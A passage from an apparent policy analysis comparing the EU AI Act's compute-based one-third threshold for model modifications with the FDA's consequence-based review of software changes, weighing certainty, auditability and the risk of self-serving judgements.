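Regulators still have reasons to use size, and the strongest is certainty. A company can usually tell in advance which side of a one-third threshold it is on. By contrast, the FDA acknowledges that the words "major" and "significant" sometimes lead the agency and manufacturers to different interpretations. It first issued guidance on the question in 1997, and two decades later published a separate software document with more than 20 worked examples.

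Size is also easier to apply. The company in the example could calculate its compute in a minute, before it started training, while answering the third FDA question requires someone who understands both the software and how patients could be harmed. A small firm that fine-tunes a model every week might not be able to afford that analysis each time.

Compute figures are also easier to audit, because auditors can check them against hardware logs or cloud bills, but need experts of their own to check an expert judgement. Most consequence-based rules let the organisation that wants to make a change decide first whether it is significant, and that organisation has an interest in finding that it isn't. An operator can argue for a long time over whether an increase in risk is "minimal".

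Counting compute can still lead to disputes. The AI Act's preamble includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data in the total, but a developer that used another model's output may not know how much compute it took to produce. If several companies modified a model in turn and each counted only its own work, each could stay below the one-third threshold even though their combined compute exceeded it.

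These advantages matter most when the criterion is used to allocate legal duties. The one-third criterion spares thousands of small modifiers from the paperwork required of a model provider, and a few errors near the threshold do little harm. Falling below the threshold would be a poor reason to skip a safety test, because the changes to a model's safety behaviour that need the least compute use millions of times less than the threshold.

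The FDA may treat a change as significant because it is extensive, but it does not exempt a change for being small. A complete rewrite of a device's core algorithm may need a new submission even if the device's performance claims and risks stay the same, because the rewrite may affect performance indirectly. For a small edit, the manufacturer still has to answer the questions about harm.
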